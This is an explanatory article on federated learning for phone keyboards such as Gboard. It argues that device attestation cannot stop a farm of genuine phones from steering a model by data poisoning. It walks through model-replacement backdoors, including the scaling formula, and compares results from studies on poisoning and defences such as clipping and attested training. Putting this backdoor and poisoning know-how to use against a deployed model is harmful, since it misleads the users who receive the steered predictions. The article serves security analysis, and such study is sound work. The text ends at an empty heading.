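# Steering a federated model with genuine phones, and why device attestation does not prevent it

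## What is the threat, and how do phones train a shared model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many devices, usually phones, without the company that runs the training seeing any one device's data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used it for several features of Gboard, its Android keyboard, including next-word suggestions, and Apple and Meta run their own systems. Users take part by typing and tapping as usual. Training software later turns a record of what they did into small changes to the model, and the company eventually sends the updated model to the app's users.

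In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues described what was, to their knowledge, the first production-level system of this kind. They wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they could not keep out fake participants by asking users to log in. Instead they used device attestation, a signed statement that a phone and its app are genuine and unmodified. In their one paragraph on attacks on the model, they wrote that this gave "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices, meaning devices whose software or messages an attacker has altered. They also listed other kinds of manipulation as potential areas of concern, such as "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model", but left them outside the scope of the paper.

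That sentence comes straight after the description of attestation, and the word "uncompromised" refers to the property that attestation checks. The engineers evidently knew that they had a defence against altered phones and that their example did not involve any.

They did not define "content farm". The term usually means a business that produces many cheap web pages to rank well in search engines and earn advertising money. Such a business does not need phones, and publishing web pages does not affect a model that learns from typing. The term therefore has to mean an operator who runs many real phones to produce input with a purpose. The closest familiar example is a click farm, where paid workers tap on advertisements or "like" buttons. Here "farm" means the operator, and "phone farm" means the installation of phones. An uncompromised phone is a genuine phone running unmodified system and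 app software, no matter who uses it or why.

The uses that Bonawitz and colleagues list for their system suggest some motives for steering a model, though they do not spell these out. The system trained models to rank the results of searches on the phone, suggest search queries as someone types, and predict the next word. A company or campaign that wants its name or slogan to appear has an interest in influencing such models but would gain little from breaking them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy, from targeted attacks, which change its behaviour in a few cases and leave the rest alone. "Steering" suggests a targeted attack.

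### A round of training in the 2019 system

Before any training begins, a participating app records what its user does in an example store, a database on the phone. The 2019 paper describes one such store, which lists the suggestions the app showed and whether the user accepted them. The paper advises developers to limit the store's size and delete entries after a set time.

A phone is available for training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. These conditions spare the owner's battery and data allowance, and they mean that phones mostly take part at night. When a phone meets them, it checks in with the server. The server selects a cohort of typically a few hundred phones from those that have checked in and instructs the others to reconnect later. In 2019 the cohort was a simple random sample of the phones connected at the time.

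Each phone in the cohort downloads the current model and a plan that specifies which examples to use, how to group them and how many times to go through them. The phone then trains the model on its own examples by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions fit those examples slightly better. It sends the resulting change in the parameters, called its update, to the server. The examples stay on the phone.

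Some phones always drop out, because the owner picks up the phone or the connection fails. The server therefore selects about 30 per cent more phones than it needs and ignores the ones that report late. If enough phones report in time, it averages their updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round with a new cohort. If too few do, it abandons the round. For Gboard's next-word model, training took about 3,000 rounds of two or three minutes each.

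Nobody sees the model's predictions during training. Once training ends, engineers test the new model on a portion of real users, compare it with the old one on measures such as how often people pick its suggestions, and release it if it does well. This test would probably detect a model that had become generally worse, but it would detect a narrow change only if one of the measures happened to cover it.

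### How the server combines the updates

The averaging rule is called federated averaging and comes from McMahan and colleagues. Write w for the model's parameters at the start of a round, Δₖ for the update from phone k, and nₖ for the number of examples on that phone. With m phones in the cohort, the new parameters are

w′ = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

A phone with twice as many examples therefore has twice the weight. (The pseudo-code in the 2019 paper counts batches of examples rather than single examples, which comes to nearly the same thing when the batches are of equal size.)

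As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has only one parameter, its estimate of how often "tea" follows "a cup of", and the estimate is currently 0.60. Three phones each take one training step, in which the phone moves its estimate halfway towards the share of "tea" in its own examples.

| Phone | Examples | Share with "tea" | Update | Examples × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +2 |
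| B | 40 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −2 |
| C | 20 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −6 |

The last column adds up to −6. Dividing by 100 examples gives an average update of −0.06, so the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Without phone C, the other two phones' updates would have cancelled out and the estimate would have stayed at 0.60. If phone C had held 120 examples with the same content, the average update would have been −0.18 and the new estimate 0.42. If the same three phones kept training for many rounds, the estimate would settle at the share of "tea" in their pooled examples, which is 0.48 when phone C has 20 examples and 0.24 when it has 120.

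Phone C may belong to somebody who only drinks coffee, or it may stand on a shelf in a phone farm, where a worker has been typing a brand name after "a cup of" all afternoon. In both cases its update is −0.30, and the phone has calculated it correctly. Phone C's difference from the others is not suspicious either, because the method is partly meant to learn from people with unusual habits. McMahan and colleagues designed it on the assumption that no single user's data represents the population and that some users produce far more data than others.

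### Why labels come from behaviour

These models learn from pairs, each consisting of a situation and the right answer to it, called the label. In many machine-learning projects, people write the labels by hand. That is not possible here because the examples stay on the phones and the engineers cannot look at them; during development they use substitutes such as text from Wikipedia. The labels therefore come from what users do. For a keyboard, the situation is the text so far and the label is the word the user typed next, so McMahan and colleagues write that "entered text is self-labeled". If a user taps a suggestion, the tap labels that suggestion as good. For photos, the label can be whether the owner shared the picture, deleted it or looked at it again.

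This works because people generally type what they mean and tap what they want. But it also means that training treats whatever the user does as the correct answer. If someone types a phrase only to influence the model, the phrase goes into the example store like any other, and there is no independent answer to check it against.

### What secure aggregation and differential privacy are for

An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. For a simple enough model, it can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Secure aggregation addresses this with a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates. The phones in a group first set up shared secrets. Each phone then uploads its update under a mask that makes it unreadable. Once enough phones have reported, they reveal just enough secret material for the server to remove the masks from the total.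 In the example above, the server would learn nothing in the table except the sum of −6 and the count of 100.

The 2019 system offered secure aggregation as an option, in groups of at most a few hundred phones because the work involved grows with the square of the group's size. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) reported in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that Google had launched Gboard models trained with it. The protection assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if its operator would like to learn more. But an operator who cannot read phone C's update also cannot check it for signs of manipulation, which makes it harder to defend against farms.

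Differential privacy addresses a separate risk, that the finished model reveals private data. For instance, a keyboard model might have memorised an address that only one person typed. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change the published result. Google applies this limit to each user's data as a whole. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the trained parameters should be statistically much the same whether the training included all of a given person's examples or none of them. To achieve this, the server usually scales down any contribution that exceeds a fixed size, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. The strength of the guarantee depends on the amount of noise and on how often one person's data is used. In February 2022 Google launched the first Gboard model with a formal guarantee of this kind, for next-word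 prediction in Spanish.

Clipping is meant to protect privacy, but it would also limit how far phone C could pull the estimate in a single round. The limit applies to each phone separately, so a farm with many phones could pull the estimate further.

### Google's redesign

By 2024 Google's engineers had become dissatisfied with training on phones, for reasons given in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Phones have too little memory and computing power for large models, and the existing system could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. Every round needed hundreds or thousands of unreliable devices to be available at the same time. Users also had no good way to verify what the server did with their updates.

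They proposed a new definition of federated learning. The earlier one, from Avent and colleagues, required each participant's raw data to stay on the device. The new one requires that participants keep control over their data and over which computations may use it, wherever those computations run.

This shift relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are sealed areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's owner and can prove which code they are running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) described an architecture based on TEEs in Google's data centres. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a training system built on that architecture was in production for Gboard.

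In the new system, phones no longer do any training. Each phone selects the relevant records from its database and prepares a compact message. It then fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs inside TEEs, along with an access policy that specifies the exact program allowed to process the data. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log, where outsiders can inspect them. If they do, it encrypts its training examples and uploads them once.

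Training starts once enough uploads have arrived. The key service releases the decryption keys only to the program named in the policy, running inside a TEE. That program selects each round's cohort from the stored uploads, so it no longer matters which phones are charging at the time. It uses other TEEs to compute the updates, then combines them and adds noise for differential privacy. The engineers who launched the run receive the model and can see which uploads went into a round, but not what the uploads contain. The keys expire after a set period, and then nobody can decrypt the data. All of this depends on the TEEs being secure, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that current ones have known weaknesses.

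This is a considerable advance for users' privacy, because outsiders can now check claims about the server that they previously had to take on trust. It was not meant to defend against farms. Eichner and colleagues list many possible adversaries, from data scientists who write intrusive queries to data centre operators, and in each case the harm they want to prevent is a breach of somebody's privacy. They include other users, but require only that those users' behaviour not weaken anyone else's protection. Their list does not cover users who behave in a certain way to influence the model.

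For a model trained in the new way, a phone contributes only examples of what its user does. In the 2019 system, the phone also ran the calculation that turned those examples into an update. An attacker who had altered the phone's software could falsify the calculation and send an update that no honest training run would produce, which is called model poisoning. That calculation now runs in Google's TEEs, under a program that the phone cannot alter.

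An attacker with a compromised device can still make up examples, but can no longer falsify anything else, because the TEEs prove which code runs on the server but not which code runs on the phone. Influencing a model by choosing the examples it learns from is called data poisoning. Avent and colleagues considered it the more natural attack for someone who can affect how data is collected but cannot change what the system computes from it. A farm is in that position under both the old design and the new one. Its phones always did the calculation correctly, so moving the calculation to the server does not weaken its attack.

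## What does attestation prove about a phone, and why does a farm phone pass?

When a message arrives over the internet, the server cannot tell what kind of machine sent it. A program on a laptop can imitate one phone or many. Device attestation addresses this problem because the phone's statement is signed with a key that other machines do not have.

### An attestation check, step by step

The server first sends a challenge, a random value that it uses only once, and the phone has to include this value in its reply. Without this step, an attacker could record a genuine phone's statement and send it again later from another machine.

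Modern phones keep certain cryptographic keys in security hardware. The operating system can request a signature from this hardware but cannot easily read the keys. On Android, the hardware then signs a statement containing the challenge and a description of the phone.

A signature proves little unless the server can verify whose key produced it, so the phone also sends a chain of certificates. Each certificate confirms the key that signed the next, starting from a root certificate that belongs to Google on Android and Apple on iPhones. The server checks every signature and compares the root with the published copy. On Android, it also checks whether Google has revoked any of the certificates, for example because a key leaked. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to run these checks on the phone itself, because a compromised phone could falsify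 the result.

Finally, the server compares the description with its requirements and admits or rejects the phone. Developers can also have a service run by the phone's maker or by Google do most of this work and return a short summary called a verdict.

### What Android and Apple certify

Google offers two forms of attestation on Android. In the basic form, key attestation, the developer's server receives the certificates and checks them itself. According to Google, a valid chain establishes that the key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and that the key has the properties listed in the certificate. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists all the entries. The format is fixed, so a developer cannot add an entry.

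The other form is the Play Integrity service, where Google evaluates the phone and returns verdicts. On phones with Android 13 or later, these verdicts are now based on key attestation, as Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains. Google moved all apps to the stricter verdicts in May 2025, according to Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*.

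Apple's equivalent is App Attest. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the app creates a key on the phone and gets an attestation for it, which the developer's server verifies once. The app then signs its requests with that key. Each signature includes a counter that must increase, so the server can detect when someone resends an old message.

The table lists what each system certifies as of 2026.

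| | Android key attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The attested key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure | The phone is a genuine, certified Android device | The key belongs to genuine Apple hardware |
| Operating system | Whether the phone started a verified system, whether its bootloader is locked, the system version and the security patch levels | On Android 13 and later, a locked bootloader and a certified system from the manufacturer; on request, a security update from the past year | No separate entry for iPhones |
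| App | Which app requested the key | Whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed | Which app it is, its version and how the developer distributed it |
| Freshness | The server's challenge | A value tied to the request, and the time | The server's challenge, and later the counter |
| User | Conditions for using the key, such as unlocking the phone | Whether the signed-in account got the app from Google Play | Nothing |

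(The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system. While it is locked, the phone's owner cannot replace the system with a modified one.)

Two entries in the last row need explaining because they seem to be about people. In Android key attestation, the certificate can record that the key works only after the user has authenticated. This rule applies to later use of the key. The phone can produce the attestation without anyone authenticating, as the Android Open Source Project notes, and a farm worker who knows the phone's PIN could satisfy the rule anyway. The account verdict in Play Integrity shows only that an account obtained the app in the normal way, and a farm can install Gboard from Google Play like everyone else.

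Google's *Integrity verdicts* describes an optional verdict that tells a developer whether other apps on the phone have permission to control input to the developer's app. A farm that operates its phones through remote-control software might trigger it. But the verdict covers only what those apps are allowed to do, and many honest people have such apps for screen sharing or technical support. It also excludes accessibility tools that Google has vetted. A farm whose workers tap the screens by hand would not trigger it.

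The Android Developers Blog (2025) presents the Play Integrity verdicts as a way to detect threats such as tampered code, emulated devices and missing security updates. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) similarly gives the example of a modified app that submits falsified quiz results. App Attest should expose that app, but it would not expose a player whose friend whispers the answers, because that player's phone and app are genuine.

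### How Google uses attestation in federated learning

The 2019 system used attestation instead of a login, which would have attached an account to every update. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote cautiously that attestation "helps to ensure that only genuine devices and applications participate".

Using attestation instead of a login kept users anonymous, but it also removed what little information the server might have had about the people behind the updates. A login identifies an account, which is at least loosely connected to a person, while attestation identifies only the kind of phone and its condition.

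Zhang and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper on Gboard that each request from a phone included an attestation token, which Google checked through an internal service similar to Play Integrity. They said the token was meant to protect "against botnets", networks of machines under an attacker's remote control. It contained no device identifiers, and the federated learning service used it only to confirm that the phone and app were intact. The service did not store or analyse the token, and discarded it along with the phone's internet address before combining the updates.

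These rules protect users well, but they also help a farm. Suppose 500 phones in one building send updates over the same internet connection. Each phone passes the check separately, and the server discards their shared IP address before it combines the updates. Google could have kept more information, since Android's key attestation can include serial numbers, but that would have undermined the anonymity that attestation was meant to preserve.

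Google's new system runs the training in TEEs on the server, and the 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues does not say whether the phone still has to attest to the server. If it does, a farm phone passes as before. Otherwise the situation is worse, because an attacker may not need phones at all.

### Why a farm phone passes

The argument that attestation does not stop a farm has three premises:

1. Attestation certifies the state of a phone's hardware and software.
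2. A farm phone is a genuine phone with unmodified software, so its state meets the server's requirements.
3. A server that relies on attestation admits every phone whose state meets its requirements.

It follows that the server admits the farm phone.

The makers' documentation supports the first premise. The second is true by definition here, because the 2019 warning concerned uncompromised phones. The third describes how such a server works. Some real phone farms may well modify their phones, for instance to automate the typing, and attestation could catch those. We can therefore conclude only that a farm can pass by leaving its phones unmodified.

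When a farm phone passes attestation, everything in its statement is true. Attackers sometimes defeat attestation, but a farm with genuine phones doesn't need to. Better security hardware would help against forged statements, but it would not solve this problem.

Suppose a phone farm and a schoolteacher buy the same model of phone and install the same updates. If the phones' attestation statements leave out hardware identifiers, as Gboard's token did, the statements differ only in random values such as the challenge and the key. If the server has no other information, no rule can admit the teacher's phone and reject the farm's.

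Stricter requirements would not change this. A server could require a security update from the past year, which would force the farm to use newer, more expensive phones. But the rule would also exclude honest people with older phones, and if it excluded enough of them, the farm's share of the remaining participants would rise. Revoking certificates is not an obvious remedy either, because Google revokes them when the keys behind them are compromised, and the farm's phones have sound keys.

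Attestation thus leaves open most of what a server would need to know about a farm:

- Who is typing. The phone may belong to the person holding it or to that person's employer. Attestation does not even establish that a person is using it.
- Why they are typing. Someone who likes a brand of tea and someone who earns a wage for mentioning it can enter the same words at the same speed.
- Whether the text is sincere. The unmodified keyboard records what the user entered, and it would do so just as faithfully if the user did not mean a word of it.
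- How many phones one operator runs. Each check concerns a single phone. Serial numbers would show that two phones are different phones, but not that the same person pays for both.

This list may only reflect what phone makers have chosen to certify so far. A future phone could also certify that a finger touched the screen, or that the face in front of the camera was the one the phone's owner had registered. Such evidence would make some farms more expensive to run, and it might even help establish who is typing, though with a considerable loss of privacy.

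Even if a phone could certify a complete recording of everything that happened to it, the recording would not show why its user was typing. A worker typing a slogan for money could produce the same recording as a supporter typing it out of conviction, because the worker's arrangement with an employer never passed through the phone. A server might be able to infer the difference by comparing many phones or finding out more about their users, but that would be a judgement about behaviour. Attestation would only guarantee that the data behind that judgement was authentic.

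### Attesting the training itself

Attestation usually describes a program as it starts. It shows little about what happens afterwards, as Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExclaveFL*. An attacker could take over the training program after the phone has passed its check, or a participant could skip a step. Several researchers have therefore proposed that devices also prove how they carried out the training. This form of attestation seems the most likely to deal with poisoned models, if any can.

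*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called Sentinel, designed mainly for military devices that train where an enemy might break into their software. Sentinel adds instructions to the training program to log its path through the code and its use of important variables. A recorder inside the device's TEE keeps this log. At the end of a round, the device signs the log together with its update and a challenge the server issued for that round.

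The server compares each training run with the path a correct run would take. It also checks that the data and settings stayed the same throughout, and that the model's parameters changed only through the proper training steps. It leaves out any update that fails a check.

The researchers tested this with 100 simulated devices that trained image classifiers. Their attacks redirected the program to malicious code or replaced its results with false ones. In the targeted attacks, the attacker wanted the finished model to misclassify any image that contained a certain trigger. With plain averaging and no defence, these attacks succeeded on 8 to 71 per cent of the images with the trigger, depending on the attack and the data, but with Sentinel they succeeded on none. On a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, the logging added 8.7 to 20 per cent to training time, with the smallest increases,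 about 9 per cent, for a model that classified text. It added less than 1 per cent to memory use.

These are good results against the attacker the researchers had in mind, who has compromised the device's software. All the attacks in the experiment interfered with the training program, which the recorder is designed to detect. The researchers also describe Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning, but it protects the examples only from the moment the program loads them and does not check where they came from.

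A farm puts its examples in the phone's store long before that. Under Sentinel, phone C from the earlier example would train correctly on the worker's brand name, and the log would match what the server expected. The server would then have proof that −0.30 was the right update for phone C's data, but the farm never needed to falsify that calculation.

ExclaveFL uses what are known as proofs of execution, which are signed evidence that a certain program turned a certain input into a certain output. Guo and colleagues designed it for organisations, such as a group of hospitals, that want to train a model together but do not fully trust each other. Each step of the training runs in a protected environment. When it finishes, security hardware signs a record that contains the hashes of the input, the program and the output. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing the data changes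 the hash.)

An auditor can then link the records. The output of one step should match the input of the next. If it doesn't, somebody altered the data in between. If a hospital skips the step that adds noise for privacy, the record for that step will be missing. Each participant also has to commit to a hash of its dataset, so the auditor can tell if it swaps the data between rounds.

In tests with four participants on cloud servers, ExclaveFL slowed training by less than 12 per cent compared with an unprotected system. An auditor needed 19 seconds to check artificially generated records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds. The prototype imitated part of the security hardware because the full design needs firmware changes that only the processor's manufacturer can make. The researchers did not test ExclaveFL on phones.

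ExclaveFL also states that it does not aim to detect a dataset poisoned before training began. It can prove that a participant ran an agreed filter on its data, such as one that removes abusive text. This would be useful against a farm if there were a filter that recognised the farm's contributions. If the filter lets them through, the auditor learns only that the filter ran correctly.

Eichner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that trusted execution environments (TEEs) were not widely available on users' devices, and that any code for them would have to fit into existing apps. They presumably meant TEEs that can run an app's own code, since Android phones already use a TEE to protect attestation keys. Google has moved Gboard's training to its own servers, which already provides the main benefit of attested training.

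An altered app could still invent examples before the upload. In principle, a phone could close this gap by proving that every example came from real touches on its screen and passed through the unmodified keyboard. But a farm worker's examples would meet both conditions, so the farm would pass this check too.

### Attestation by the server, and "Sybil" attacks

The papers on Google's new system discuss both attestation and attacks by fake participants, but they don't offer a defense against phone farms. In the attestation they describe, the server proves itself to the phone, and the attacker they consider is the company that operates the server.

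In device attestation, the phone supplies the evidence and the server decides whether to trust it. When a phone in the new system checks the server before uploading, the server supplies the evidence and the phone decides. This check gives the company no information about its users. A farm phone performs it like any other phone, and the encryption then hides the farm's examples along with everyone else's.

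The confusion over fake participants comes from the term "Sybil attack", which means one party posing as many participants to gain more weight than one participant should have. A farm fits this description, even though its phones are real. Eichner and colleagues use the term for a different worry, that a dishonest server operator might invent users to expose a real one.

For example, suppose a system adds up one number from each user and may release the total only if at least 100 users have contributed. If the operator wants to know Anna's number, it can add 99 invented users who all contribute zero, and the total will be Anna's number.

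The new design uses differential privacy to prevent this. Before Anna's phone uploads anything, it can verify that the program will add enough noise to hide her contribution even if everyone else is fake. The paper's claim of robustness to Sybil attacks means that Anna's privacy survives them, though the system may still admit the 99 fake users and count their numbers.

A farm's operator wants the farm's contributions to change the result. The operator isn't trying to learn anything about Anna and has no reason to submit zeros. A guarantee about Anna's privacy does not by itself stop the farm from changing the result.

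### What attestation does achieve

Attestation still makes steering a model considerably harder. Without it, an attacker could write a program that posed as thousands of phones, and each additional participant would cost almost nothing. Altered apps fail the check, and so do ordinary emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. Google certifies an emulator for playing Android games on a PC, but gives it a separate label that applies only to apps released for that platform. Each additional participant therefore requires a real phone that somebody has to buy, charge and connect to the internet.

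Attestation also makes the app's rules harder to evade. In the design that Eichner and colleagues describe, the phone keeps a log of its past contributions and can use it to check whether it may take part again. A farm phone running the unmodified app is bound by this limit, while a modified app could ignore the log and contribute as often as its owner liked.

So if the server requires attestation, a farm that keeps its phones genuine can influence the model only by using the app. The operator can choose what the workers type and on how many phones, but the unmodified software does everything else as Google intended.

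## How does a farm's power differ from that of an attacker with compromised devices?

A farm can pass attestation by leaving its phones unmodified, but it then cannot do anything that requires altered software. The table compares the farm with two attackers without that restriction. One has altered real devices, for instance by infecting other people's phones with malware. The other runs fake clients, which are programs that pose as phones.

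| | Altered devices | Fake clients | Farm of genuine phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Anything, including text nobody typed | Anything | Whatever workers can enter in the app |
| Update | Anything | Anything | Only what the official code calculates from the examples |
| Size of the update | Unlimited, unless the server clips it | Unlimited, unless the server clips it | Limited by the examples and by any clipping |
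| Timing | Can adapt to the current model whenever the server selects the device | The same | Can keep phones charging and online, but cannot adapt to the model |
| Number of participants | As many devices as the attacker can break into | As many as the server accepts | As many phones as the operator can buy and run |
| What attestation stops | Altered systems and apps, unless the attacker defeats the check | Nearly all of them, because a program has no valid hardware key | Nothing |
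| Cost of one more participant | Breaking into another phone and keeping control of it | Almost nothing without attestation | A phone, a connection and somebody's time |

The rows on updates apply only to the 2019 design, because phones in Google's new system upload examples and not updates.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sets out the costs of altered devices. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them (remove the restrictions on changing the system). The attacker could also rent a network of infected phones or build one through security holes in a popular app. Either way, the attacker would have to evade malware scanners and attestation, and might have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app's training code. A farm has to buy the phones but avoids all the other expenses.

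None of these attackers can make the server select a particular phone. However, Daly and colleagues report that in the older system, phones that were available more often or at unpopular hours were more likely to be selected. This would have favoured a farm whose phones are always charging. The new system uses every stored upload equally often, so a farm no longer has that advantage.

An altered phone in the older system could also read the model it received and tailor its update to it. A farm's phones received the same model, but the operator could not read it without breaking into the phones. The operator could not infer it from the keyboard's suggestions either, because those came from a different model than the one in training.

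### How one altered phone can outweigh a cohort

The difference between data poisoning and model poisoning is clearest in model replacement, an attack that Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues named in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The attacker first trains a version of the model that works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. Researchers call such a hidden change a backdoor. In a keyboard model, it might make one brand name appear after a certain phrase.

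Averaging would normally dilute this version until little of it remained, so the attacker exaggerates it in advance. Suppose m phones have equal weight, w stands for the current parameters and x for the parameters the attacker wants. If the attacker controls phone m, the update that produces exactly x is

Δₘ = m(x − w) − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ₋₁)

The attacker does not know the other phones' updates. But late in training they largely cancel out, so it is enough to send

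Δₘ ≈ m(x − w)

The attacker therefore multiplies the desired change by the size of the cohort, and the server's division by m undoes the multiplication. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the factor as n/η, where n is the total number of participants and η is the server's learning rate. It equals m if the server replaces the old model with the plain average.)

Suppose the model estimates that "tea" follows "a cup of" with probability 0.60. The cohort has 100 phones of equal weight, and the updates from 99 of them cancel out. An attacker who controls the last phone wants to lower the estimate to 0.10, a change of −0.50, so they send an update of −50. The server divides this by 100 and applies the resulting change of −0.50, which lowers the estimate to 0.10 in a single round.

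A farm phone cannot send an update of −50, because the official code moves the estimate halfway towards the share of "tea" in the phone's own examples, and that share cannot be below zero. The lowest possible update is therefore −0.30, which brings the estimate to 0.597 when one phone in a cohort of 100 sends it. Even if all 100 phones belonged to the farm, the estimate would fall only to 0.30 in that round. With one farm phone in every cohort, it would eventually settle at 0.594.

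Clipping removes the advantage of exaggerating an update. If the server scales every update down to a size of at most 0.30, the attacker's −50 becomes −0.30, and the altered phone has the same effect as the farm phone.

In a real model with millions of parameters, clipping alone does not make a farm and an attacker with compromised devices equally powerful. Clipping limits the size of an update, but a compromised phone can still send an update in any direction within that limit. It could concentrate the whole permitted change on the few parameters that matter for one phrase. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also had the attacker train the model to stay close to what a server would classify as normal, so that the update did not stand out.

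A farm running honest client code cannot choose the direction of its update, because the phone calculates the update from examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. If one input rises slightly, the result rises by the same amount or not at all, so the slope is always 1 or 0. An attacker who writes the update directly can report a slope of 500, which no choice of data will produce.

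Under secure aggregation, clipping also depends on honest code, because the server cannot see individual updates and each phone has to clip its own before masking it. An altered phone could skip this step, but a farm phone running the official app could not. Google's new system can instead clip updates in the server's TEEs, where no phone can interfere.

Exaggerated updates are therefore mostly a past concern for Gboard. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that all new federated training of language models for the keyboard's production features had to use differential privacy, which in practice involves clipping.

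### What the same attack achieves with data alone

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured how much an attacker loses by poisoning only the data. They trained a next-word model on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as a participant and including 100 in each round. The backdoors resembled what an advertiser might want, such as having the model suggest "Bing" after "search online using".

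When the server selected a single attacker in a single round, model replacement raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100 per cent. That accuracy then declined gradually as other users' updates overwrote the backdoor. The model's accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. An attacker who poisoned only the data failed to introduce the backdoor.

Data poisoning did work when attackers were present throughout training, but it took far more participants than model replacement. To reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent, model replacement needed 0.01 per cent of participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for data poisoning: 2.5 per cent in their results and 0.5 per cent (400 of 80,000 participants) in their introduction. One altered device therefore did as much as either 250 or 50 data poisoners, depending on the figure used. In a similar test with images, model replacement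 with 1 per cent of participants did as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent.

Even these figures may overstate a farm's power, because the data poisoner in the comparison could also change how fast and how long the phone trained, which the official app would not allow. But a farm may not need 50 per cent, since an advertiser might be content if the brand appeared noticeably more often.

Backdoors that began with a common phrase also faded sooner, probably because other users typed the same phrase and continued it differently. Rare phrases lasted longer because few honest updates changed the parameters involved. A farm should likewise find an unusual phrase easier to target, but fewer people would see the result.

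Since 2018, researchers have come to see gradual attacks as more realistic than sudden ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers it realistic for attackers to contribute to a backdoor over many rounds, because they need no special access, and considers model replacement less realistic. It also notes that the effect may fade if only one participant attacks. A farm would attack gradually, using many phones.

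### How much damage realistic numbers of attackers do

By 2021 many researchers believed that a few malicious participants could ruin a federated model. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, thought the experiments behind this belief were unrealistic. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy had typically assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50 per cent of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 per cent of them.

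One proposal, based on surveys and discussions with specialists, sets much lower limits on the share of participants an attacker could control in systems that train on consumer devices. An attacker who has to break into phones and falsify updates might control up to 0.01 per cent. One who only tampers with data might reach 0.1 per cent, because tampering is easier to do on many devices.

They then simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 in each round, and attacked the models with the strongest methods they could find or devise. Their data poisoners mislabelled examples, while their model poisoners trained the model in the wrong direction and scaled up the result. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent when the server used plain averaging with no defence.

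| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning by 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Model poisoning did more damage than data poisoning on every dataset, with a tenth of the participants. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, however, because elsewhere in the paper Shejwalkar and colleagues put the losses at about 5 percentage points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses the order.

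The data poisoners in these tests also had far more data than a phone would normally hold. Each trained on 20,000 or 50,000 examples, while an ordinary participant had about 20 in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR10. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the poisoners to 100 times the ordinary amount, which they considered realistic, the damage became negligible. They recommended capping the size of each participant's dataset as a simple defence.

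With clipping or more elaborate robust aggregation rules, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point at the realistic shares. They concluded that federated learning was "highly robust in practice even when using simple, low-cost defenses".

Their explanation for the results without a defence was that the server selects few participants, so many rounds include no attacker. This held in their simulations. If 0.1 per cent of participants are malicious, a cohort of 50 contains one in about one round out of 20. But Daly and colleagues trained Gboard models with cohorts of 6,500, and at the same share such a cohort would contain six or seven. Even at 0.01 per cent, nearly half of all rounds would include an altered phone. (Neither paper gives these figures, which follow from the shares and cohort sizes.)

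Larger cohorts make clipping indispensable against model poisoning, because one exaggerated update can ruin an unprotected round. They change little for a farm, since seven phones out of 6,500 still contribute only about a thousandth of the average.

The study supports the view that a small farm could not noticeably degrade a keyboard model. It provides much less evidence about steering one, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks and measured overall accuracy. If predictions after "a cup of" make up one in every 10,000, a farm could corrupt all of them and lower overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, which would look like a complete failure in the table above.

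Shejwalkar and colleagues did not intend their limit of 0.1 per cent to apply to farms. They assumed that production systems are adequately protected against Sybil attacks, and argued that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. This is reasonable advice against fake clients, but better attestation would still admit genuine phones. The number of phones a farm could run depends on money and logistics, which the study did not examine.

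### What newer tests add

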